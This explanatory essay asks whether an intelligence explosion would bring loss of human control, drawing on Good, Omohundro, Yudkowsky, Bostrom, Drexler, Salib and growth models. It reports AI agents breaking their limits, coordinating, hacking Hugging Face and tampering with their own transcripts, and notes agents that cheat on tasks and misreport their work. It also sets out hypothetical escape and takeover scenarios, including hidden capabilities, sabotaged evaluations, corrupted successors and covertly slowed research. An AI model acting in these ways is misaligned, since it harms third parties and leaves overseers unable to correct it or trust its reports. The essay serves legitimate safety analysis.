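# Does explosive AI progress go together with loss of human control?

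## What the claim says and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a large AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Writers have discussed the possibility since the 1950s, and many of them also describe humans losing control of AI systems. These are distinct events, though they are easy to confuse because they are so often discussed together. An intelligence explosion concerns how fast AI improves, while loss of control concerns who can correct or stop it. Anyone who says they belong together therefore needs to argue for the connection.

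### Good's argument and the vocabulary that grew from it

The statistician Irving John Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and the intelligence explosion that followed would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

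Quotations of Good's claim often leave out the condition that the machine be docile. A book extract in Gizmodo says that discussions of AI rarely omit his reasoning, which it calls a "simple and elegant proof". Connolly, Althaus and Skipper quote the full sentence in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, but Ord (2026) stops before the docility clause in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The omission is reasonable in a paper about the mathematics of growth, but it matters for the link with control. The condition can hold or fail, so Good's full sentence allows for an explosion that people control as well as one that they don't. He was hopeful enough to open his paper with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

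Alan Turing had been more pessimistic than Good. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes a 1951 passage from Turing in a timeline of early arguments. In it, he expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long, and "therefore" to take control at some stage, whereas Good's "provided that" left open whether humans would keep control.

The process behind Good's argument is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. Ord applies the term whether people do almost all of the work, none of it, or any share in between. He also includes loops that only speed up progress by some multiple or that soon fizzle out. An intelligence explosion is thus one possible result of recursive self-improvement. Takeoff, which can be fast or slow, is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level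 ability to far beyond it.

Some authors define "recursive self-improvement" more narrowly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, reserves the term for a state in which a company's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks using software tools) can design and develop their successors autonomously. This definition already excludes people from the development work, which makes part of the link between speed and a lack of human direction true by definition. Ord uses the term more broadly, so the link remains a question for evidence.

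*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent description of the loop. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. AI systems that get better at research and development (R&D) act as additional researchers. This larger workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's compute, meaning its computing hardware and running time, could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Software improvements allow the quickest loop, because a company can use a better system in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.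 Whether the loop accelerates or fades depends on whether AI labour grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### Three meanings of "outside human direction"

People use the phrase for at least three situations, which differ in what anyone could do about them.

Delegated autonomy means that AI does long stretches of work without step-by-step instruction because its developers authorised it to. For example, Chan and colleagues report that, by the own count of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Pistillo and colleagues divide this kind of delegation into three parts: doing the work, reviewing it, and deciding what to do and what to approve. Decision-making has been delegated least, and senior staff still make the consequential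 go/no-go choices. Even if a company delegated all three parts, it would have granted that authority itself, and it might or might not be able to take it back.

An AI system takes unauthorised action when it acts outside the scope its developers or users set, whether or not it has lasting aims of its own. In July 2026, OpenAI had assigned roughly 1,200 internal agents to cybersecurity evaluations, isolated from one another. Chan and colleagues describe how agents in this group coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised internet access, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face for private information and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity.

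Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or redirect important AI systems. The example has to be hypothetical. Chan and colleagues imagine more capable systems that keep running outside their operators' infrastructure and form persistent, hard-to-contain networks that act against human interests.

Authors draw this last boundary in different places. Pistillo and colleagues count temporary as well as permanent cases as loss of control, and sort events into three degrees: deviations, "bounded" loss of control and "strict" loss of control. They place a series of incidents from 2026 in the bounded class, which covers events that people can still contain, though perhaps with great effort or heavy losses. If loss of control instead means that correction is no longer possible, an event that people can still contain is an unauthorised action, however serious. The choice of boundary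 greatly affects how strong the link looks, as the arithmetic below shows.

The claim that explosive progress goes together with AI outside human direction is very plausible if "outside human direction" means delegated autonomy. A few thousand employees could not give step-by-step instructions to a workforce equivalent to millions of researchers, so nearly any explosion that runs on automated research will involve a great deal of delegation. The inference from delegation to an explosion is much weaker. Companies already delegate core research tasks to teams of AI systems, but Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from automating AI R&D have not yet reached the level that would trigger an explosion.

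If "loss of control" means unauthorised action, the case for the claim is still fairly good, because more agents doing longer tasks have more chances to exceed their instructions. An explosion without any such incident would be surprising. But the Hugging Face break-in happened without an explosion, so such incidents are poor evidence that one is under way.

Humans would lose control only if monitoring, the power to halt a training run, the option of going back to an older system and the authority of outside institutions all failed or stopped mattering. Compressing years of progress into months does not entail this. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make a similar point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* about an even stricter endpoint, permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and every realistic means of restoring it. They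 write that delegation alone does not establish that endpoint, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing a system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Each step from delegation to disempowerment needs its own evidence.

A high figure for delegated work is therefore weak evidence about whether an explosion would end in loss of control. Getting from "AI leads a quarter of the research" to "AI is outside human direction" and then to "people have lost control" requires changing what the words mean. Explosion and loss of control may still be connected. Pistillo and colleagues hold that the risk of losing control does not depend on an explosion, but also that recursive self-improvement could sharply increase it. These claims are compatible, and together they describe a tendency for loss of control to accompany an explosion.

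### Four combinations

In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon distinguished an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, which could destroy everything people value, from a controlled one, which would benefit humanity enormously. They recommended ways to make the controlled kind more likely. Slower progress can also be controlled or uncontrolled, so there are four combinations of speed and control.

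Good's condition describes an explosion in which people keep control. Ord lists measures that developers or legislators could apply to recursive self-improvement, including careful monitoring, monthly limits on capability increases, and compulsory pauses at set capability levels. Such measures could keep people in charge of a very fast process, although some would also slow it. Control in this sense is different from a good outcome. According to Muehlhauser's timeline, Good wrote in 1959 that such machines would need human-friendly goals. Machines with those goals might treat people well even if nobody could stop or redirect them, but people would still have lost control.

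Most alarming accounts describe explosive progress combined with loss of human control. Pistillo and colleagues call one route to this outcome a "misalignment cycle". It begins when a company uses a misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, in its research. The AI influences the training of its successor so that the successor is also misaligned, and it sabotages the evaluations that would have revealed the problem. The company then gives the more capable successor the same role.

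In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2019) expect slower progress, with humans keeping control. They separate intelligence from what they call techne, which has improved considerably over human history while intelligence has changed little, and which varies more from person to person. If machines come to surpass people in techne, they argue, the transition will probably be prolonged, and human organisations could control the AI. They conclude that effort should go into strategies for control rather than strategies that assume control is impossible. Their argument relies on the same link between speed and control, since it treats slow progress as a reason to expect control.

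The remaining combination, slower progress with loss of control, gets less attention. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how extensive delegation and institutional dependence could gradually reduce human agency without any acute disaster. Every transfer of authority might be lawful and deliberate. People would discover the loss only when they tried to reverse it and found no workable way to do so. If this path is at all likely, avoiding explosive progress does not guarantee that humans keep control.

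### The claim as a set of probabilities

"Explosive progress and loss of control go together" can mean several things, which we can distinguish using conditional probabilities (the chance of one thing given another). As an invented example, suppose that 100 futures are equally likely. Progress is explosive in 20 of them, people lose control in 30, and both happen in 12. Actual forecasters have given very different probabilities for both events.

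| | Control lost | Control kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosive progress | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Slower progress | 18 | 62 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Of the 20 explosive futures, 12 (60%) are uncontrolled. Those same 12 make up 40% of the 30 uncontrolled futures. Of the 70 futures in which people keep control, 8 (about 11%) are explosive. In this example, "most explosions would be uncontrolled" and "most losses of control would happen without an explosion" are both true, because the first is about the 20 explosive futures and the second is about the 30 uncontrolled ones.

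Explosive progress and loss of control are linked if people lose control more often in explosive futures than in slower ones. In the example, they lose control in 12 of the 20 explosive futures (60%) and 18 of the 80 slower ones (22.5%). If speed and control were unrelated, people would lose control in 30% of the explosive futures, the same share as in all futures, which would be 6 rather than 12. The association is therefore strong, but people still stay in control in 8 of the explosive futures.

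The probabilities in the two directions can differ much more. Suppose that only 5 futures in 100 are explosive, that 3 of those are uncontrolled, and that the total number of uncontrolled futures is still 30. The chance that an explosive future is uncontrolled is still 60%, but now only 10% of uncontrolled futures are explosive. Someone who thinks explosions are unlikely can therefore agree that they would be this dangerous and still expect most losses of control to happen more slowly.

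A looser definition of loss of control can make the warning true more often while making its connection to explosive progress almost disappear. Suppose any serious unauthorised action counts, and 90 of the 100 futures then qualify, including 19 of the original 20 explosive ones. The share of explosive futures in which control is lost rises from 60% to 95%. But 71 of the 80 slower futures also qualify, or 89%, so knowing that progress was explosive barely helps predict whether control was lost.

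Even a strong association would not show the cause, and what anyone could do about it depends on the cause. Any of four causes could produce a pattern like the one in the table. An AI with its own aims could drive the explosion by working to improve itself or its successors. Developers could make progress explosive by removing human approval from AI research. Speed itself could destroy control, because people could no longer follow and correct what AI systems do. Or people who keep control may choose to go slower so that they can keep their systems tested, supervised and correctable.

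## Whether an AI pursuing its own aims would drive an explosion

In the best-known account of how explosive progress and loss of control go together, a misaligned AI causes both. The AI improves itself because a more capable version would better achieve its aims, and it does so faster than anyone can respond. This account holds only if the AI has both a motive to improve itself and the means, chiefly computing hardware.

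### The classic picture

The standard argument that an AI would have a motive to improve itself comes from Stephen Omohundro's *The basic AI drives* (2008). A goal-seeking system predicts the consequences of its possible actions and picks those most likely to meet its goals. Those actions include changing its own software or hardware. A good change helps with everything the system does afterwards, so it can help far more than any single step towards the goal. This holds for nearly any goal, so Omohundro concluded that almost all AIs will have a drive to improve themselves. By "drive" he meant a tendency that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

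He doubted that designers could counteract the drive to self-improve. In a talk on the same subject, Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he called the attempt "a hopeless task", because a system with a built-in aversion to changing itself would treat the aversion as one more problem to solve. He preferred to accept self-improvement and make sure that self-improving systems behave as people want. He also noticed that many changes would be bad from the system's own point of view, and this later became the basis of the main objection to his argument.

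Whether an AI's motive to improve itself would lead to an explosion depends on how much each improvement helps with the next one. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the return on cognitive reinvestment and illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, so it grew about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes before Fermi's team shut the reactor down. This was slow enough to control because a small fraction of the neutrons are released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had been enough on their own to give 1.0006 new neutrons for each one, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same growth would have taken less than a second and a half.

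Yudkowsky used the reactor to illustrate how a small change in returns can turn a process that people can supervise into one that is over before they react, not as evidence about AI. In his explosive scenario, the first AI to get sustained returns rewrites its own software, or buys or steals access to far more hardware. It can do this quickly because it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. Yudkowsky contrasted this with an "intelligence combustion", in which no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress and people have some chance to adapt. He also pointed out that, unlike uranium, which does not push a control rod back out, a goal-seeking AI may look for ways around whatever limits it. Like Good, he did not treat speed as bad in itself. He thought a sudden takeoff could be good or bad, depending on the AI's goals.

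Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) combines these ideas into a four-phase takeover scenario. Human researchers first build an AI and do most of the work of improving it. The AI then becomes better than they are at designing AI, which leads to an intelligence explosion. Next, it plans in secret and hides its abilities. Finally, it acts openly once people can no longer stop it. The explosion comes before the takeover, while the AI is still its developers' project and runs on hardware they supply.

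The argument that an AI would have a motive to improve itself has changed little since 2008. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's recent book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, since being smarter helps with almost any aim.

### Improvement without a self-improving agent

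Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible but disagreed with this account of what would drive it. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that the most direct path is the automation of research, in which self-transforming AI agents have no natural role.

He summarized his reasoning in a talk that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019). AI systems come out of research and development, which is a collection of tasks. AI automates tasks, so it will come to automate the ones that produce AI, and the technology will then improve recursively. No step requires a system that has aims of its own or that modifies itself. One system might generate training data, another might propose a change to an algorithm, and a third might test it. Each finishes its job, and the developers use the results to build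 better systems for all three jobs. Drexler called the end state "comprehensive AI services", a range of services wide enough to cover any task, including the development of new services.

He also made an argument about timing that applies directly to Yudkowsky's scenario. Any technique that lets an agent improve itself can also be used to make better AI, so developers could use it in ordinary research, and would probably do so first. By the time a strongly self-modifying agent appeared, the world would already have superhuman AI services, and the agent would lack the head start that would let it pull away from everyone else. This is a strong argument against the idea that a modest AI could leave the rest of the field behind just by starting to edit its own code, though it is weaker if an AI makes the key discovery itself and keeps it secret.

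Drexler did not claim that this world would be safe, and he expected AI services to help malicious people and make dangerous agents easier to build. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he compared his predictions with the large language models that had since appeared. He thought his abstract model still fitted well, and pointed to language models generating training data for other language models. But he had expected many specialised systems, and a single general technology had turned out to provide most of the services. He conceded that general agents looked easier to build than he had thought and seemed likely to be developed, though he still saw little value in them.

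Current practice in AI laboratories supports Drexler's view of what drives improvement. Companies already delegate core research tasks to AI systems, and Chan and colleagues report that some research staff delegate all their coding. By Anthropic's count, AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The companies assign this work, pay for the hardware and use the results in the next system, so the work so far has not required any AI to want to improve itself.

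The classic picture is more accurate about the AI workers themselves. They are general-purpose agents that can complete research tasks that take human experts hours or days. Chan and colleagues note that they sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent what they have done. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 worked around their restrictions much as Yudkowsky's control rod comparison suggests.

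Disagreement among people who expect very fast progress also suggests that such progress can occur without misaligned aims. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted experts' public statements into camps. One camp expects whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Another expects humanity to lose control of such AI and probably to die out or be permanently disempowered. The two camps largely agree about the pace, which they expect to come from AI systems taking over AI research, but disagree about whether the operators would stay in charge. Many people who forecast an explosion evidently do not think it requires an AI that pursues its own aims, though their beliefs do not prove what will happen.

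### Whether an AI would want a more capable successor

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib (2024) disputes that an AI would be motivated to improve itself. He accepts the usual reasons for thinking that a highly capable AI would endanger people: its goals could be anything, many goals make it useful to acquire resources and resist being switched off, and giving it the right goals is hard. He argues that the same reasons apply to an AI considering whether to build a better one, because the better AI would be more powerful and might not share the original's goals. Salib says that words such as "fear" and "want" can be read as metaphors here, since the AI only has to act as if it had such states for the argument to work.

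Salib argues that being able to copy its own goal into a new system would not necessarily give an AI an advantage over human developers. In his example, a machine's training rewarded it for making paper clips. Suppose first that the reward covered only the clips the machine itself made. A successor with the same reward would care about its own clips, so the two machines would compete for metal.

Suppose instead that both machines are trained on the same reward, computed by the same code. Training may still not instil the goal that the reward describes. The first machine may have learned to value bending metal into clips, because bending earned the reward. Its successor might discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting. The successor would then do better on the reward but be a failure by the first machine's standards, because it would use up metal on casting rather than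 bending.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation and have observed it in small systems. In one experiment that Salib describes, the designers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a virtual environment where keys were scarce. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it gathered all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. To avoid passing the wrong goal to a successor, an AI would have to find its real goals among billions of numerical parameters, which human researchers cannot yet do. Salib concludes that aligning a successor is roughly as hard for an AI as it is for people.

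Whether an AI holds back from self-improvement depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning the result. Salib works through the six possible orders, and the last two have the same outcome.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Salib's initial danger rating |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves itself, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
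| Improve, align, recognise | Improves itself to the limit without a pause | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can improve itself | Low |
| Align first, then the others in either order | Improves itself to the limit as soon as it can | High |

He considers the third row by far the most likely, because most people can follow the argument that a more powerful AI might have conflicting goals, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He adds that alignment would be likely to come before self-improvement only if it were fairly easy, in which case people should solve it soon as well. This reassurance is limited, because an AI with a simple aim may find that aim easier to pass on than people find the full range of human values, although the main difficulty may be passing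 on any aim reliably.

Salib used the third row to predict that progress would level off for a time once AI reached roughly human level, at least if the AIs could influence it. He first posted the paper in May 2023, when GPT-4 could already explain the danger but did not seem very good at AI research. AI systems have since become much better at that research while alignment remains unsolved, so events have so far followed the order he described. But AI systems show no sign of reluctance in the work that companies now delegate to them. Today's systems may lack lasting aims to protect, in which case neither his argument nor Omohundro's applies to them.

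#### Replies to Salib

One reply is that an AI could make itself more capable without changing its aims, by running on faster hardware, running more copies of itself, or using better tools. Salib answers that copies may be rivals if each one's goal refers to itself, that large groups of agents often behave in ways no member intended, and that building better chips would take a lot of conspicuous activity. He also suggests that an AI running vastly faster might develop new priorities. The point about rivalry looks doubtful for current systems, since the agents in the Hugging Face incident cooperated even though OpenAI had isolated them from one another. That was one episode and one kind of task, but it counts against a theory in which separate agents start out as competitors.

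Improvement of this kind could also be large. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of capability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the capability. Part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, and much of the rest comes from better software, which lets the same hardware run many more copies of a system. However, some of the savings come from training a new, smaller model, which brings back the risk of changed goals. And a huge group of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one brilliant one. The reply holds for a substantial amount of improvement, though it may not cover an entire explosion.

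A related suggestion is that an AI could change itself in small steps, check the results and restore a backup if its goals had shifted. Salib, posting on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, answered that it makes no difference whether the AI modifies itself or builds a separate successor, because a system whose goals had shifted would want to keep the new ones. This answer works if the modified system controls the backup, but not if the original keeps running and tests the modified version before giving it any power, as a careful human developer would. The original would then need tests that the new version could not fool, and people have not perfected those.

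Another reply is that the AI would solve alignment first and improve itself afterwards. Salib agrees, so the dispute is about how long this would delay self-improvement. An AI that had learned to align successors with itself would not protect people, since its own aims would still be the wrong ones. Salib hopes that people would solve alignment before AI does because both would start at about the same level. That is uncertain, because AI systems can already do some of the relevant research. Chan and colleagues mention one AI safety problem on which AI systems working autonomously found better solutions than human experts. That problem is much narrower than alignment as a whole, but the result gives some reason to expect a short delay.

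Fear of rivals is harder for Salib to answer. Even if no AI wanted to improve itself, each might do so because the others could. Salib thinks AIs could cooperate better than people do, because they could show one another their code, or predict one another's behaviour as copies, and because there would be very few of them at first. But showing code helps only if the other AIs can work out what goals it contains. Salib acknowledges that this may be hard, and it is much the same problem that makes alignment difficult.

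Human developers add to the pressure on an AI to improve itself, because they keep building better systems and, as Salib himself notes, are likely to stop running the old ones. An AI that declines to improve itself therefore cannot count on staying as it is. Suppose, for illustration, that its aims have a 30% chance of surviving in a successor it builds and a 5% chance of surviving in whatever its developers build next. Its aims would probably be lost either way, but building the successor would give them a better chance than waiting. This reply seems to me the strongest of the three as long as developers are racing.

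 It holds only while they race, though, and it gives the AI a reason to hurry that comes from people.

Salib also raises the opposite possibility, that AIs that feared both a dangerous successor and their own replacement might covertly hold back human research on more capable systems. In that case, loss of control would go with slower progress.

An AI's own motives matter less than this debate implies, because developers have their own motive to build stronger AI. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively* grants that an AI may be unable to build a stronger one that shares its values, but replies that the makers of any AI capable of the work will have it do the work anyway. Salib's argument is compatible with this. He warns that people could push AI to superhuman levels themselves, for example by running millions of human-level AIs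 that coordinate freely, which is close to what an automated research laboratory would be.

### What an escaped AI could do with limited hardware

Chan and colleagues calculate how large such a workforce could be by counting tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. OpenAI alone has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day with its models. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

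Besides today's running costs, the estimate assumes that all of this hardware is used for research, with none left for customers. It also measures only the available labour. Twenty million researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster than a few thousand do, because they would duplicate one another's work and wait for the same computers to run their experiments.

Suppose an AI escapes and obtains 0.1% of that hardware, a figure chosen only for illustration. It could generate 10 billion tokens a day, enough for the equivalent of 20,000 researchers, with a range from 2,000 to 200,000. Even 2,000 researchers would make a large research organisation. The AI could do serious harm if it used these resources for cyberattacks or other hostile work.

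An escaped AI would still be poorly placed to set the pace of AI progress. The developer it escaped from would have a similar AI and a thousand times as much labour. If progress were proportional to labour, the escaped AI would need a thousand years to match one year of the developer's progress. If research is so hard to divide up that ten times the labour only doubles the output, it would need eight years. The true figure could lie between these or outside them, but the escaped AI falls behind in both cases. It would have to double its share of hardware about ten times to match the developer's.

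Training time is another obstacle. Chan and colleagues say that the largest training runs can now take three months or more. A three-month run would take 250 years on one-thousandth of the hardware, or two and a half years with a method a hundred times as efficient. The AI could instead improve a model it already had, which takes less compute, but nobody knows how much more capable the model could become that way.

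These comparisons would change if the escaped AI had made an important discovery that the developer lacked, or if the developer stopped its own research. They would also change if the AI had already taken over and could redirect the world's hardware, but any explosion that followed would then result from lost control. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI avoids the shortage by acquiring orders of magnitude more hardware early on. Much of the argument depends on that step, which is harder when companies are already using the largest computing clusters for the same purpose.

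An escaped AI could be dangerous without causing an explosion. The LessWrong commenter expects AI to become capable of taking over the world before it can build a more powerful AI that perfectly shares its values. The commenter cites a scenario from Yudkowsky and Soares's book in which an AI called Sable becomes dangerous before solving its own alignment problem. If the commenter is right, people could lose control during a period of ordinary progress.

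### A misaligned AI inside the laboratory

The situation is very different if the misaligned AI never leaves. Suppose a company uses it as its main research system and trusts it, unaware of its aims. The AI then has the whole workforce of perhaps 20 million researcher-equivalents, along with the hardware for experiments and training, and the company wants it to work as fast as possible. It would lose nearly all of this by leaving. Progress could be explosive even though the people nominally in charge had lost the ability to correct the AI.

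Chan and colleagues suggest that as people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice a problem and less of the expertise needed to fix it. A misaligned system could then corrupt the development of its successors, as in the cycle that Pistillo and colleagues describe. This is still a hypothesis, and Chan and colleagues give no real example of an AI corrupting its successor's aims.

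Salib's argument makes it less likely that the cycle would keep one AI's aims in power over several generations. The AI would have to pass its aims on accurately, which Salib thinks it cannot easily do. Its failure could help people if the developers' training gave the successor the aims they intended. But the successor might instead end up with aims that neither the developers nor the earlier AI intended. The earlier AI could probably spoil the developers' attempt at alignment more easily than it could align the successor with its own aims. People could then lose control to a series of systems with shifting aims, without any one AI planning it.

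Even here, the AI's aims would explain little of the speed. An aligned AI with the same ability and hardware could do research about as fast. The misaligned one might go faster if it skipped safety work that the company wanted, or slower if it spent effort on concealment or delayed a successor that threatened it. This laboratory is fast because the company has automated its research and supplied it with an enormous amount of compute. Cutting that supply would slow the work whatever the AI's aims were, but it would not by itself restore control, because the misaligned system would still be writing the code, reviewing the results and training its replacement.

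## What growth models require for explosive progress

Economists who model AI research are less sure of an intelligence explosion than Good, who wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) respond to him that new ideas may become too hard to find, or that a scarce input such as compute may limit the feedback loop. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that such a loop "supplies no growth law by itself". Growth models reduce the question to a few numbers that researchers can try to measure, and we can ask whether each one depends on people being in control.

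### The standard model

Most of these models adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the amount of research labour. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

One way to measure A is by how little compute it takes to train a system to a given level. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of about 700.

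The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra researchers speed up progress. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and at lower values they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of A, E^λ / A^β. If the staff stays the same size and β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

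Automation changes this because better software then supplies more labour. Chan and colleagues consider two ways in which it could do so once AI does all the research. If better software makes AI cheaper to run, a company can run twice as many automated researchers each time A doubles. If better software instead makes each AI more capable, they assume that the gain is worth a proportional increase in numbers, which they call potentially questionable. In both cases E is proportional to A, and the growth rate becomes

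(1/A) · dA/dt = c · A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, or in other words if r = λ/β, the returns to research effort, is above 1. At exactly 1, the extra labour just offsets the extra difficulty and software keeps growing at a constant rate. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last even though AI does all the work. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from the available evidence that feedback of this kind could overcome diminishing returns.

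### Ten times faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues average estimates for three subfields of AI research to see how quickly progress might accelerate. This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. When A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or 2.64, while the greater difficulty of new ideas divides it by 2^1.01, or 2.01. The growth rate is then 1.31 times as high, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.

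In the calculation, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency. The growth rate rises 1.31-fold with each doubling, so it takes about eight and a half doublings, rounded up to nine, to reach ten times its starting value.

| Doubling | Months it takes | Months since the start | Growth rate afterwards, compared with the start |
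|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.5 | 2.3 times |
| 6th | 1.1 | 15.1 | 5.1 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.2 | 11.4 times |

After about 17 months, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take roughly five weeks. The first three doublings take more than ten of those months, and the last three take two.

The equation cannot hold for much longer than that. If each doubling kept getting shorter by the same proportion, A would become infinite after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues point out that this is impossible, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Economists have also tested such equations mainly against growth of a few percent a year.

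The timing depends on more than r. Like many other models, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) assumes that λ cannot exceed 1, because researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. Setting λ to 1 and β to 0.72 leaves r at 1.39, but the tenfold speed-up then takes about 23 months, six months longer. Progress is still explosive, so the delay matters less than whether r is above 1.

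### How uncertain r is

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) produced the three estimates behind the calculation using historical data on AI progress. Chan and colleagues report central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90% credible intervals of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, only the last of which is entirely above 1.

The pace of progress depends heavily on where r falls within these intervals. If r were 0.73 and β stayed at 1.01, each doubling would take about 21% longer than the last, and nine doublings would take around eight years instead of 17 months. Both durations assume that AI does all of the research.

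Compute grew rapidly over the period covered by the historical data, so some of the progress that researchers credit to better software may have depended on more hardware. Chan and colleagues say this would bias estimates of r upwards, which is a problem for a calculation that holds hardware fixed. The true value could also be higher than estimated, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and a more capable AI may be worth more than a proportional increase in numbers. Ho and Whitfill also had to measure research labour by counting the people who published papers in each field, and this measure can be too high or too low.

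The calculation also leaves out the jump in speed that might come as soon as full automation arrives. A simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, includes this jump. Forethought imagines AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. That gives 900 times as much labour but no more compute for experiments, so Forethought expects a much smaller speed-up in software progress, between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8.

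Forethought gives about 60% odds that progress keeps accelerating after the jump. It assumes that r will then be between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and spreads the probability evenly over the logarithm of r. This puts 58% of the probability above 1, where progress accelerates. The range is based on historical data, adjusted for scarce compute and for AI getting smarter, so the 60% is an informed judgement.

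The simulation gives a probability of about 60% that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about 20% for ten years. "Progress" here includes recent gains from both more compute and better software. Since the simulation holds compute fixed, software also has to produce the gains that would have come from compute, so three years of progress requires six years of software improvement.

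An initial jump can produce a burst of progress even if r is below 1. Suppose software has been doubling every three months, as Forethought assumes, and full automation makes progress eight times as fast. If each doubling then takes 21% longer than the last, software still doubles nearly 11 times in the first year instead of four. But by the end of the year, the pace is back to about one doubling every three months. Observers who see only the first few months could easily mistake this for a self-sustaining explosion.

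### Whether compute sets a ceiling

The most serious objection to a software-driven explosion is that researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and experiments use compute. Even millions of automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the objection with a formula that economists use for production from two inputs. If K is compute, L is research labour and both have equal weight, the speed of progress is

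speed = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other. When ρ is negative, they replace each other poorly. Set K, L and the speed all to 1 today, and then increase L while K stays fixed. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero, and the speed approaches (½)^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.4 this is 2^2.5, or 5.7. Ten times as much labour makes progress 2.4 times as fast, a hundred times as much makes it 3.9 times as fast, and a million times as much makes it 5.6 times as fast. No amount of labour gets it to 6.

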